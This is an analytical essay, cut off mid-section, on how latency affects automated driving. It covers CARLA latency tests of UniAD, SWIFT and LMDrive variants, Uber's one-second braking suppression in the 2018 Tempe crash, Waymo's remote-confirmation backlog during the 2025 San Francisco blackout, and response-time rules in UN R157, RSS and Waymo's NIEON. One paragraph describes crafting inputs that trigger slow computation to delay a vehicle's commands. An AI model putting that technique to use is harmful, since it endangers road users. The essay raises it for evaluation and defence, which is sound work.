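Testing how delay affects driving requires a closed loop. Most researchers run CARLA in its synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for each command. CARLA also has an asynchronous mode that does not wait, but Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) advise against it in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* because no common clock controls the simulator and the driving software. The simulator keeps producing frames at high speed, which can lose data, overflow buffers and crash the test. The simulated time that passes during one decision would also depend on how fast the simulator runs, so the test would not measure the driving software alone.

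Their alternative keeps CARLA in synchronous mode but charges for the time. The software measures how long each inference takes and then advances the simulation under the held action:

n = max(0, whole part of (inference time / step length) − 1)

Here n is the number of control updates the car skips. If n is at least 1, the car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings for n + 1 steps. For example, with steps of 50 ms, an inference time of 130 ms is 2.6 steps. This rounds down to 2, so the car skips one update and keeps those settings for two steps, or 100 ms.

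A model can take almost 100 ms without penalty, because the formula gives n = 0 for an inference time of 99 ms, the same as for 10 ms. This hardly matters for a model that takes half a second, but many developers are now aiming for about 100 ms.

Ji and colleagues first ran UniAD, a driving system that combines perception, prediction and planning in one network, at fixed decision rates. They used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with difficult encounters such as cut-ins and emergency braking. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. UniAD scored 32.85 at one decision a second, 37.55 at ten and 40.63 at 24, and its score changed little at higher rates.

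The team suggests that very high rates may harm driving, because the car reacts to every error in perception. The scores give little support for this. Those at 24 and 30 decisions a second differ by less than a point, which is smaller than a drop of almost two points between a slower and a faster rate elsewhere in the same series, presumably due to chance. Comfort did decline, however, as the share of smooth driving fell from 0.42 at one decision a second to 0.28 at 20.

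### SWIFT with delayed commands

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on the same routes with *SWIFT*, a driving system developed by the company Hello Robotaxi and two universities. SWIFT divides the work between two graphics processors. A large video model on one processes the recent camera history and updates its description of the scene once a second. A small action model on the other combines the latest description with the current camera images and plans a path in 109.9 ms. The description is 1.0 to 1.9 s old when the action model uses it.

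In the standard test, the simulator waits for the action model, so the model's 109.9 ms of computation does not count. The team repeated the test with injected delay, without changing the model's weights. Each command took effect a set time after the model read the cameras, and until then CARLA kept running with the previous throttle, brake and steering settings. The team ran all 220 routes three times at each delay, with different random seeds.

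| Delay | Driving score (mean ± standard deviation across seeds) | Successful routes out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.30 ± 0.32 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.62 ± 0.58 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 ± 1.66 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 ± 0.50 | 6 |

The spread between seeds is much smaller than the drops, so chance cannot explain the drops. But the seeds repeat the same routes with the same trained model, so the spread does not measure how much the results would vary on other roads.

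The step from 0 to 100 ms is the easiest to interpret. The model decides ten times a second in both cases, so only the delay changes, and it lowers the score by 4.7 points. SWIFT needs about 100 ms to compute, so 75.62 is a better estimate of its performance than the published 80.30. This matters for rankings because the next best system in the paper's comparison scored 79.31. That score also comes from a simulator that pauses during computation, and that system takes 2.5 s per decision. Nobody knows how the systems would rank if each had to drive with its own delay.

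At 500 and 1,000 ms, the model also makes fewer decisions, because it starts a new one only when the last command has taken effect. At 1,000 ms, it decides once a second, and each command's action age rises from one second to two before the next command replaces it. The drop to 11.32 therefore combines the losses that Riemer and colleagues call inaction and delay. To separate them, the team could have started a new decision every 100 ms and applied each command one second later.

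Holding the last action probably makes the collapse worse. SWIFT plans a path for the next four seconds, but the test freezes the pedals and steering wheel during the delay, so the car cannot follow the rest of its last path. Robot arms that work through an action chunk do not have this problem. Another of the team's tests supports this explanation. When they removed the current images from the action model, leaving it with a scene description at least a second old, the driving score fell by only 10.8 points. The model still knew its current speed and target and could correct its steering ten times a second. Outdated traffic information therefore seems to have hurt the driving much less than going a second without any correction.

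The model also had no training for late commands, so the 69-point drop is the effect of this delay on SWIFT as built. The unavoidable loss may be much smaller.

Wang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 ms, but they tested nothing between 100 and 500 ms, so they cannot place the limit that precisely. The performance of the driving models in the multi-resolution study had already collapsed at 200 ms, while SWIFT still had a driving score of 50 at 500 ms. The tolerable delay evidently varies with the model and the routes.

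At one decision a second, UniAD scored 32.85, almost three times SWIFT's score with a one-second delay, although SWIFT scores twice as high as UniAD without a delay. These scores suggest that UniAD is far more robust, but the reversal may not be real, because Ji and colleagues do not make clear whether commands in their fixed-rate runs also took effect late or the car only decided less often. Another of their results suggests that the fixed-rate runs were mild. When they added waiting time to an accelerated version of UniAD and accounted for it with their formula, its score fell from 38.92 at 22 decisions a second to 29.95 at four, which is lower than the original version's score at one.

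### Thinking slowly and steering quickly

Like SWIFT, *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a slow model for understanding and a fast one for acting. It starts from LMDrive, which drives in CARLA by following written instructions. LMDrive's seven-billion-parameter language model reprocesses the whole history of the drive at every decision, which takes 59 ms with ten frames of history and 169 ms with a hundred. Each tick of the simulation lasts 50 ms, so LMDrive decides only on every second tick and repeats its last command in between.

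The new version runs the same language model every fourth tick, or five times a second. Each time, the model processes only the newest frame and adds the result to a store of its earlier internal calculations. A much smaller action network reads this store and the current camera frame at every tick and outputs five points for the car to follow. The calculation takes about 32 ms per tick, however long the drive has lasted.

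Between updates, the store falls up to three ticks behind. To prepare the action network for this, the team trained it with stores that were out of date by a random amount. This training reduced the error in the predicted points from 0.037 to 0.031 m even in a test with an up-to-date store, so it seems to have made the network more accurate in general.

The team also ran the new action network at LMDrive's slower rate, which helps to separate better decisions from fresher ones.

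| System | New commands per second | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 10 | 37.0% | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| New action network | 10 | 82.1% | 0.45 | 34.0 |
| New action network | 20 | 94.0% | 0.37 | 32.9 |

An infraction factor of 1 means no infractions. Replacing the action network without changing the rate raised route completion by 45 points, and doubling the rate added another 12. More recent commands reduced departures from the route from 11.3 to 4.3 per kilometre and red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9. The whole gain in driving score came from the new network, and the faster rate made no clear difference. As in Doom, how much of the gain comes from timing and how much from decision quality depends on the measure.

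The evidence is thin. The test covered 32 routes, with two runs for the first and last rows and one for the middle row, and the driving score varied by up to 1.6 points between runs. The low-level controller that turns the points into steering and braking was still tuned for ten commands a second, which may have limited the faster version's performance.

More importantly, the CARLA simulator paused until each decision was ready, then applied the command as if no time had passed. In the running system, a complete step, including the handling of sensor data, took 58 ms, longer than the 50 ms tick. The experiment therefore compares how often the car decides but leaves out the delay of each decision. The formula of Ji and colleagues would not have corrected this, because it gives n = 0 for 58 ms.

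The new system drove further along its routes than LMDrive but hit other vehicles more often, with 11.2 collisions per kilometre compared with 3.2. It met more traffic because it drove further, but that alone does not explain the higher rate per kilometre. Li, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their network has not learned to negotiate traffic safely. A system can be fast enough to stay in its lane and still make bad decisions around other cars. On eight long routes in an unfamiliar town, the new system completed 85.4% of the distance, but its many collisions and red-light violations reduced its driving score to 2.96. LMDrive completed only 12.7% but scored 5.98, largely because it stood still.

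### When computing time depends on the scene

Testing with a constant delay, as in *System1-Arena*, leaves out any extra computing time in urgent moments. UniAD needs extra time when its OccFormer module, which predicts which areas other road users will occupy, finds a possible collision. UniAD then runs an additional calculation to adjust the planned path. Ji and colleagues found that this calculation adds more than 150 ms each time and typically starts when an obstacle appears ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 m in 150 ms, which can turn a full stop into a collision in the braking example.

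When the team ran UniAD with its actual computing times on their test computer, it averaged 2.31 decisions a second and scored 30.69. It had scored higher at steady rates, with 35.59 at three decisions a second and 32.85 at only one. The team attributes the lower score to occasional long delays. That explanation fits the mechanism, but the steady runs may have been too mild for a fair comparison, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs.

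Removing OccFormer tests this more directly, because the extra calculation then never starts. UniAD's driving score rose from 30.69 to 35.89, even though OccFormer is intended to prevent collisions. The average rate barely changed, from 2.31 to 2.59 decisions a second. Removing the module that recognises lanes and road edges instead raised the rate more, to 2.72, but the score only to 32.24. The timing of the delays therefore seems to matter more than their average length.

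Removing either module changes UniAD's decisions as well as its timing. Without the lane module, more than half of all collisions were with fixed structures, so part of the difference between 35.89 and 32.24 is a loss of decision quality. OccFormer's predictions may also have been unhelpful regardless of how long they took to compute. A cleaner experiment would keep UniAD intact, record all its delays and play them back in random order. The average and longest delays would stay the same, but the long delays would no longer coincide with obstacles, so any rise in the score would have to come from the timing.

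An attacker could delay driving software's next command with an input that triggers extra computation. If the software takes longer when it detects many objects or a possible collision, the input could be designed to cause those detections. Every decision could still be correct for the frame it came from, so a paused test would show nothing unusual. Testing with random delays would not reveal the weakness either, because an attacker looks for the slowest case and can try to produce it at the worst moment. Evaluators would have to search for inputs that maximise computing time, as they already do for inputs that cause wrong answers.

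Designers can limit the delay by capping the work that the software does on each frame, for example by stopping the path adjustment after a set time and using the best path found so far. The delay then has a known maximum, whether the cause is heavy traffic or an attack. However, the software calculates less thoroughly in the scenes that trigger the cap, so it avoids longer delays by making worse decisions. A test with a fixed delay is more informative for such a system, provided that the evaluator injects the maximum delay and leaves the cap on.

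## Two road events in which automated vehicles acted late

An automated vehicle can also act late because its designers programmed it to wait. In March 2018, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, withheld emergency braking for a second before it hit and killed a pedestrian. In December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco waited at dark traffic lights until remote staff answered their requests for confirmation.

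### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. It was night, and a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat alone in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had access to the car's records.

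| Time before impact | Speed | Software's classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian; classified as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary |
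| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; software begins to withhold braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Wait ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Operator takes the steering wheel |

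The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

The software tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 s before it recognised the danger. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

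### Why the software waited

The software normally changed speed gently. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

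If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits after the one-second delay, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

In Tempe, the car was roughly 22 m from the point of impact when the system began suppressing its response for one second. During that second, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, averaging 18.7 m/s, and travelled about 18.7 m. Less than 4 m remained when the alert sounded.

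Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Needless hard braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. Before Tempe, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't state how many of these, if any, followed a false alarm.

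The trade between false alarms and delay can be written as a simple rule. Assuming that one second is long enough to expose every false alarm, braking at once is better if:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the hazard is real, H is the extra harm that waiting causes if it is, and F is the harm from braking hard unnecessarily. If H is 100 times F, the car should brake at once whenever p is above about 1%.

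Waiting therefore makes sense only if H is small. Uber's design relied on H being small because an attentive operator was expected to brake during the one-second wait. But the operator had no signal that the software was waiting, and the wait applied only to emergencies, when a second matters most. UniAD's extra path calculation had a similar flaw, since it usually ran when an obstacle appeared ahead.

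The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected more strongly to the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and found that this rule had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber removed both features after the collision. It first shortened the one-second suppression period, then eliminated it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m, compared with 29 m at 45 mph, so fewer situations call for emergency braking. Uber's report is therefore weak evidence about how many false alarms the software would have produced at its earlier speeds.

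### Bad judgement and late action in the same rule

The policy itself suppressed braking for one second, so the resulting loss counts as part of decision quality. If a slow computer had delayed braking by the same second, the loss would have counted as the time component, even though the car would have followed the same path.

The distinction still matters for testing. A simulator that pauses during computation does not show the delay caused by a slow computer, but it would show a deliberate one-second wait, because the simulated car keeps moving during it. A benchmark of computing time would miss that wait because the software was producing its outputs on schedule.

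The NTSB's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the car could have done once it recognised the hazard. The table assumes that the pedestrian was 22 m ahead and would still have been there when the car arrived.

| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| Slowing only for the planned turn, as happened | 17 m/s |
| Braking within Uber's limits, building up at 5 m/s³ | 14 m/s |
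| Immediate braking at 7 m/s² | 8 m/s |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s², the most the car could achieve | close to zero |

Removing only the suppressed second would have lowered the impact speed by just 3 m/s or so, because Uber's software needed up to 1.4 s to build up to full braking. The last row is borderline because the car would have needed about 21 m to stop, which is so close to the distance left that rounding in the published times could change the result. Brakes also take a moment to respond, which would add to the stopping distance.

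Uber's software switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system started braking 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, the braking reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

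Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, so the figure of 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. A test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general result. Thatcham re-enacted the collision on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy, and the factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed. Even with recognition as late as in Tempe, acting promptly and braking hard could have made a large difference.

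Within Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 s before impact to stop in time. If the software had recognised the danger before then, it would not have classed the situation as an emergency and would not have suppressed braking for a second. When Uber simulated the collision with software from September 2018, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. Uber had changed this software after the collision, so the simulation shows that these faults could be fixed but is little evidence of how the new version would handle unfamiliar situations.

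The two faults therefore interact. Removing the one-second wait lowers the impact speed if the recognition fault remains, but makes no difference once that fault is fixed. As in the Doom experiment, the share attributed to each fault depends on which one the evaluator corrects first.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 s before impact and looked up about 1 s before it.

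According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped the car by starting to brake fully within 1.9 s of entering the straight section of road, which the car reached 3.9 s before impact. This estimate seems cautious because it apparently subtracts the 2.1 s needed for a full stop from the time to impact. A car moving at constant speed covers the braking distance in about half that time, so an attentive driver may have had almost another second to start braking. This strengthens the NTSB's conclusion.

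The NTSB also found that Uber's management contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The Board named two further contributing factors. The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did not supervise testing adequately.

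The safety of the one-second braking delay depended on one operator's attention, which Uber rarely checked. Uber had disabled the factory braking system and removed the second operator, and its own software would not brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and slow answers added to congestion.

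Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until someone answers. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the company reports no notable problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars then stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

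A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo officials told a San Francisco City Hall hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are available at any one time to help the company's entire global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each answer takes 30 s, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. The queue stays short at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 it grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes more than two minutes to reach a person. The 30 s and the request rates are illustrative, and Waymo's filing gives neither.

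Testing a single car would not reveal this delay. Each request might get an answer within seconds until the same event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once. Running several Doom tests in parallel caused a similar problem on a small scale.

### How much the slow answers contributed

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the outage and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes cars held up by traffic or other drivers, so it is an upper limit on the stops caused by slow confirmation. Waymo has acknowledged that delayed answers contributed, but its figures don't show what share of the stops they caused. The company at first withheld the number of stops from the commission as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

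In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. This matches the total city officials gave at the hearing, which Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* as more than 60 vehicles moved manually. CBS News describes 63 as the number of cars stopped in junctions, but this is probably the same count of retrieved vehicles. Some retrieved vehicles were parked out of the way, and many cars that blocked a junction may have driven off without help.

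The cause of the delays is also somewhat uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base. In its accounts, Waymo blames the surge in requests and does not mention lost connections. Both may have contributed, since a car that needs an answer has to wait whether its request is queued or never arrives.

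The timing of the trouble is some evidence for Waymo's explanation. The cars followed the same policy and faced the same kind of dark signals throughout, but they apparently coped while answers were quick and got stuck when answers became slow. This resembles a test that keeps the policy fixed and varies the delay, except that other conditions changed too. It was getting dark by 5 pm and traffic had become more disorderly, which could have made the cars less certain and the junctions harder to clear.

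The stationary cars also got in the way of emergency services. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo's filing mentions two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves. The director of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold to the company, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo's two cases are compatible with the director's count of at least four junctions because the police sometimes called Waymo or a tow truck instead of moving the car.

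### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power failure. According to Wang, a Waymo product director said at the March hearing that cars with this information no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals.

This change removes the queue because the cars no longer ask remote workers for confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and it hasn't published how often a remote worker stopped a car from making a mistake. If that was rare, the change adds few mistakes. Otherwise, the company has accepted some additional wrong decisions in exchange for less delay, much as Uber did when it abolished action suppression. More staff would have shortened the wait without changing the cars' decisions, but Waymo would have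 had to pay them to be available for rare emergencies.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address.

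Stalled cars remained a problem after the December outage. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for automated vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

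### What a car should do while it waits

The Tempe car was travelling at more than 40 mph during its one-second wait, so it covered nearly 2 m of the remaining distance every tenth of a second. A safer default would have been to alert the operator and brake moderately while the software checked the hazard. If the alarm had proved false, the car could have released the brakes, but it could not recover the distance it covered while waiting. Braking at 3 m/s² would have slowed it to 16.3 m/s by the end of the wait, instead of 18.1 m/s. The gain is small because the software recognised the hazard so late. Moderate braking also carries some risk of a rear-end collision, but less than an emergency stop.

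A car waiting before a dark junction is in a much better position because it isn't approaching anything, so standing still for ten seconds is a sensible default. But the harm grows with the length of the wait and the number of cars, and it falls mainly on people outside the car. For example, a fire engine behind it has a deadline that the car's software may have no information about. Uber's software stopped waiting after one second, but Waymo's cars had no limit on their wait.

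A suitable default for a robotaxi would therefore change with time. The car could wait briefly before entering the junction, then pull over if nobody has answered, or cross as at a four-way stop if its own sensors show that this is safe. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. That may be true of one car on a quiet street, but pulling over is harder in gridlock. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. A default that would be safe for one car may therefore fail when several cars carry it out independently.

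## Judging whether an automated vehicle reacts in time

An investigator who calls an action late needs a standard for how soon the vehicle should have acted. For the Tempe collision, the NTSB used an attentive human driver as the standard. Regulators and developers have tried to write such standards in advance, as formulas that anyone can apply to a car. This section examines a UN regulation, a following-distance formula from the driving-technology company Mobileye, and Waymo's model of an attentive driver. All three include a response time, but it starts at different moments.

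### A cut-in under the UN rules

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

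A system must avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex offers two models of a competent and careful human driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. In the first model, timing starts when the centre of a neighbouring car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which is further than cars normally drift. The driver needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 s to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 m/s². The driver perceives a danger only if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s.

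Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves into its lane. The closing speed is 5.6 m/s. The table shows the shortest gap from which the model driver avoids a collision.

| Time on the clock | Model driver | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | other car leaves its normal wandering range | 10.0 m |
| 0.4 s | has perceived the risk | 7.8 m |
| 1.15 s | starts braking | 3.6 m |
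| 1.75 s | reaches full braking | 0.7 m |
| 2.18 s | has slowed to the other car's speed | 0 m |

Under the model, a collision is unpreventable if the gap is shorter than 10 m. The gap closes by almost two thirds of that distance before the brakes act. An automated car that started braking half a second sooner could avoid the collision with a gap of about 7.2 m. The regulation states that a system may prevent some collisions that a human could not.

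The second model driver has a reaction time of 0.75 s but anticipates the risk. In the same example, this driver starts to respond at a gap of about 42 m, as soon as the other car moves sideways on a course that would lead to a collision. The braking is gentle at first, reaches 4 m/s² once the gap is below about 29 m, and exceeds that only below about 8 m. The first driver would see no danger until the gap had shrunk to 11 m. The two models therefore differ much more in when the driver recognises the danger than in how fast the driver then reacts. A paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, describes how both models are used to separate preventable from unpreventable events.

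The main text of the regulation also contains a binding rule for cut-ins. It starts from the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if, at that moment:

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the car brakes at 6 m/s² to the other car's speed, divided by the closing speed to give a time. The 0.35 s allows for any further delay, including the build-up of braking force. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand and the car keeps a steady speed. The system therefore has about 1.07 s (0.72 s + 0.35 s) from the first visible movement to effective braking.

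In the example, the time to collision must exceed 0.81 s, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 m. Whether this rule is stricter than the first driver model depends on how quickly the other car moves sideways. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide, the lane is 3.5 m wide, and the gap is measured when the model driver's clock starts. If the car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the rule requires the system to cope with gaps down to 8.8 m, whereas the model driver needs 10 m. At 0.5 m/s, the rule covers only gaps above 13.1 m, and the model driver can cope with smaller ones. The same regulation can therefore require a system to cope with a cut-in under one test but not under the other.

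### Ten seconds for a human to take over

When a lane keeping system can't continue, it signals the driver to take control. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and must intensify within 4 s. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least 10 s after the first warning before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

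When an event is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in 10 s and needs another 163 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the system must issue the request at least 524 m before the event. When an event is unexpected, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however close the event is.

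Stopping is the default action here. The clause sets a minimum wait of 10 s for the driver's benefit, but no maximum. The wait can also begin long after the driver has stopped paying attention. The system may treat a driver as available if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 s. It can then warn an unresponsive driver for up to 15 s before it issues the request. A driver could therefore be asleep for 55 s before the car starts to stop. This is acceptable only because the system must keep avoiding collisions throughout, a task that Uber's software in Tempe left to its operator.

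None of this applies to robotaxis on city streets. The United Nations calls the regulation a first regulatory step and has been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

### A following distance that depends on the response time

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take a different approach. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets no limit on how long a car may take to respond. It calculates how much room the car must leave, given its response time. For a car following another in the same lane:

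minimum gap = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v is the speed of the rear car, w the speed of the front car and ρ the response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes at B, its hardest expected rate. The rear car keeps accelerating at a for time ρ, then brakes at b, the minimum rate it can be relied on to achieve. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

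If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 40.4 m for a response time of 0.5 s and 56.5 m for 1.0 s. The extra half-second adds 16.1 m. A car travels 10 m in that time at 20 m/s, and the other 6.1 m come from the assumption that the car is still accelerating, which also lengthens its braking distance.

A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes too small, there is still just enough room for the worst case, so if the car responds within the response time ρ and then brakes, it either stops in time or regains a safe gap. The same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this part of the model, produced with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

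The guarantee holds only if the car's response time never exceeds ρ, so setting ρ to an average is not enough. He and Shi measured a mean delay of 522 ms in Autoware and a maximum of 1,418 ms. With the same speeds and braking rates, the required gap would be 41 m for the mean delay and 71 m for the maximum. A car that kept a 41 m gap would be safe by the formula on a typical decision but too close on a slow one. RSS also assumes that hardware and software work as designed, so other methods are needed to rule out a computer that stalls under load.

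The braking assumptions can matter more than the response time. With a response time of 0.5 s, the gap falls from 40.4 m to 12.8 m if the developer claims that the rear car can always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4. Halving the response time from 1.0 s would shorten the gap much less. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would raise the 40.4 m gap to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because cautious ones block traffic and optimistic ones make the proof worthless on a real road.

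Under RSS, a slow system can be safe. A car that needs a full second to respond can comply by staying further back, just as the car in the braking example could compensate for its delay by driving more slowly. Judging such a car by its response time alone would be unfair because it ignores the gap, but an evaluator still needs the response time to tell whether the gap is long enough.

### Starting the clock at the moment of surprise

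Waymo's NIEON model describes how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. The name stands for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict", and no real person drives like this all the time. *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains why Waymo rejected a fixed reaction time. In laboratory experiments, people respond to a clear signal such as a brake light. On the road, a conflict may develop gradually, and it is often unclear when the signal began. Waymo argues that a fixed reaction time is too long for human drivers in sudden conflicts and too short in gradual ones.

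NIEON instead starts the clock when another road user first does something that contradicts the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises the idea as a gradual accumulation of surprising evidence until the need to respond is clear. Suppose a driver with a green light expects a car on a side road to stay behind its line. The clock starts when that car begins to move out. The interval from there until the evidence is sufficient is the ramp-up time. Response time is a linear function of it:

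response time = c + k × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. With illustrative values of 0.5 s for c and 0.8 for k, the modelled response would come after 0.74 s for a ramp-up of 0.3 s and after 2.1 s for a ramp-up of 2 s. People mark the start and end of the ramp-up by hand, following written rules for each type of conflict.

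After the response time, the model driver brakes or swerves. Its braking is harder and builds up faster than in the first UN model, reaching 8.3 m/s² in 0.28 s.

### Sixteen simulated conflicts

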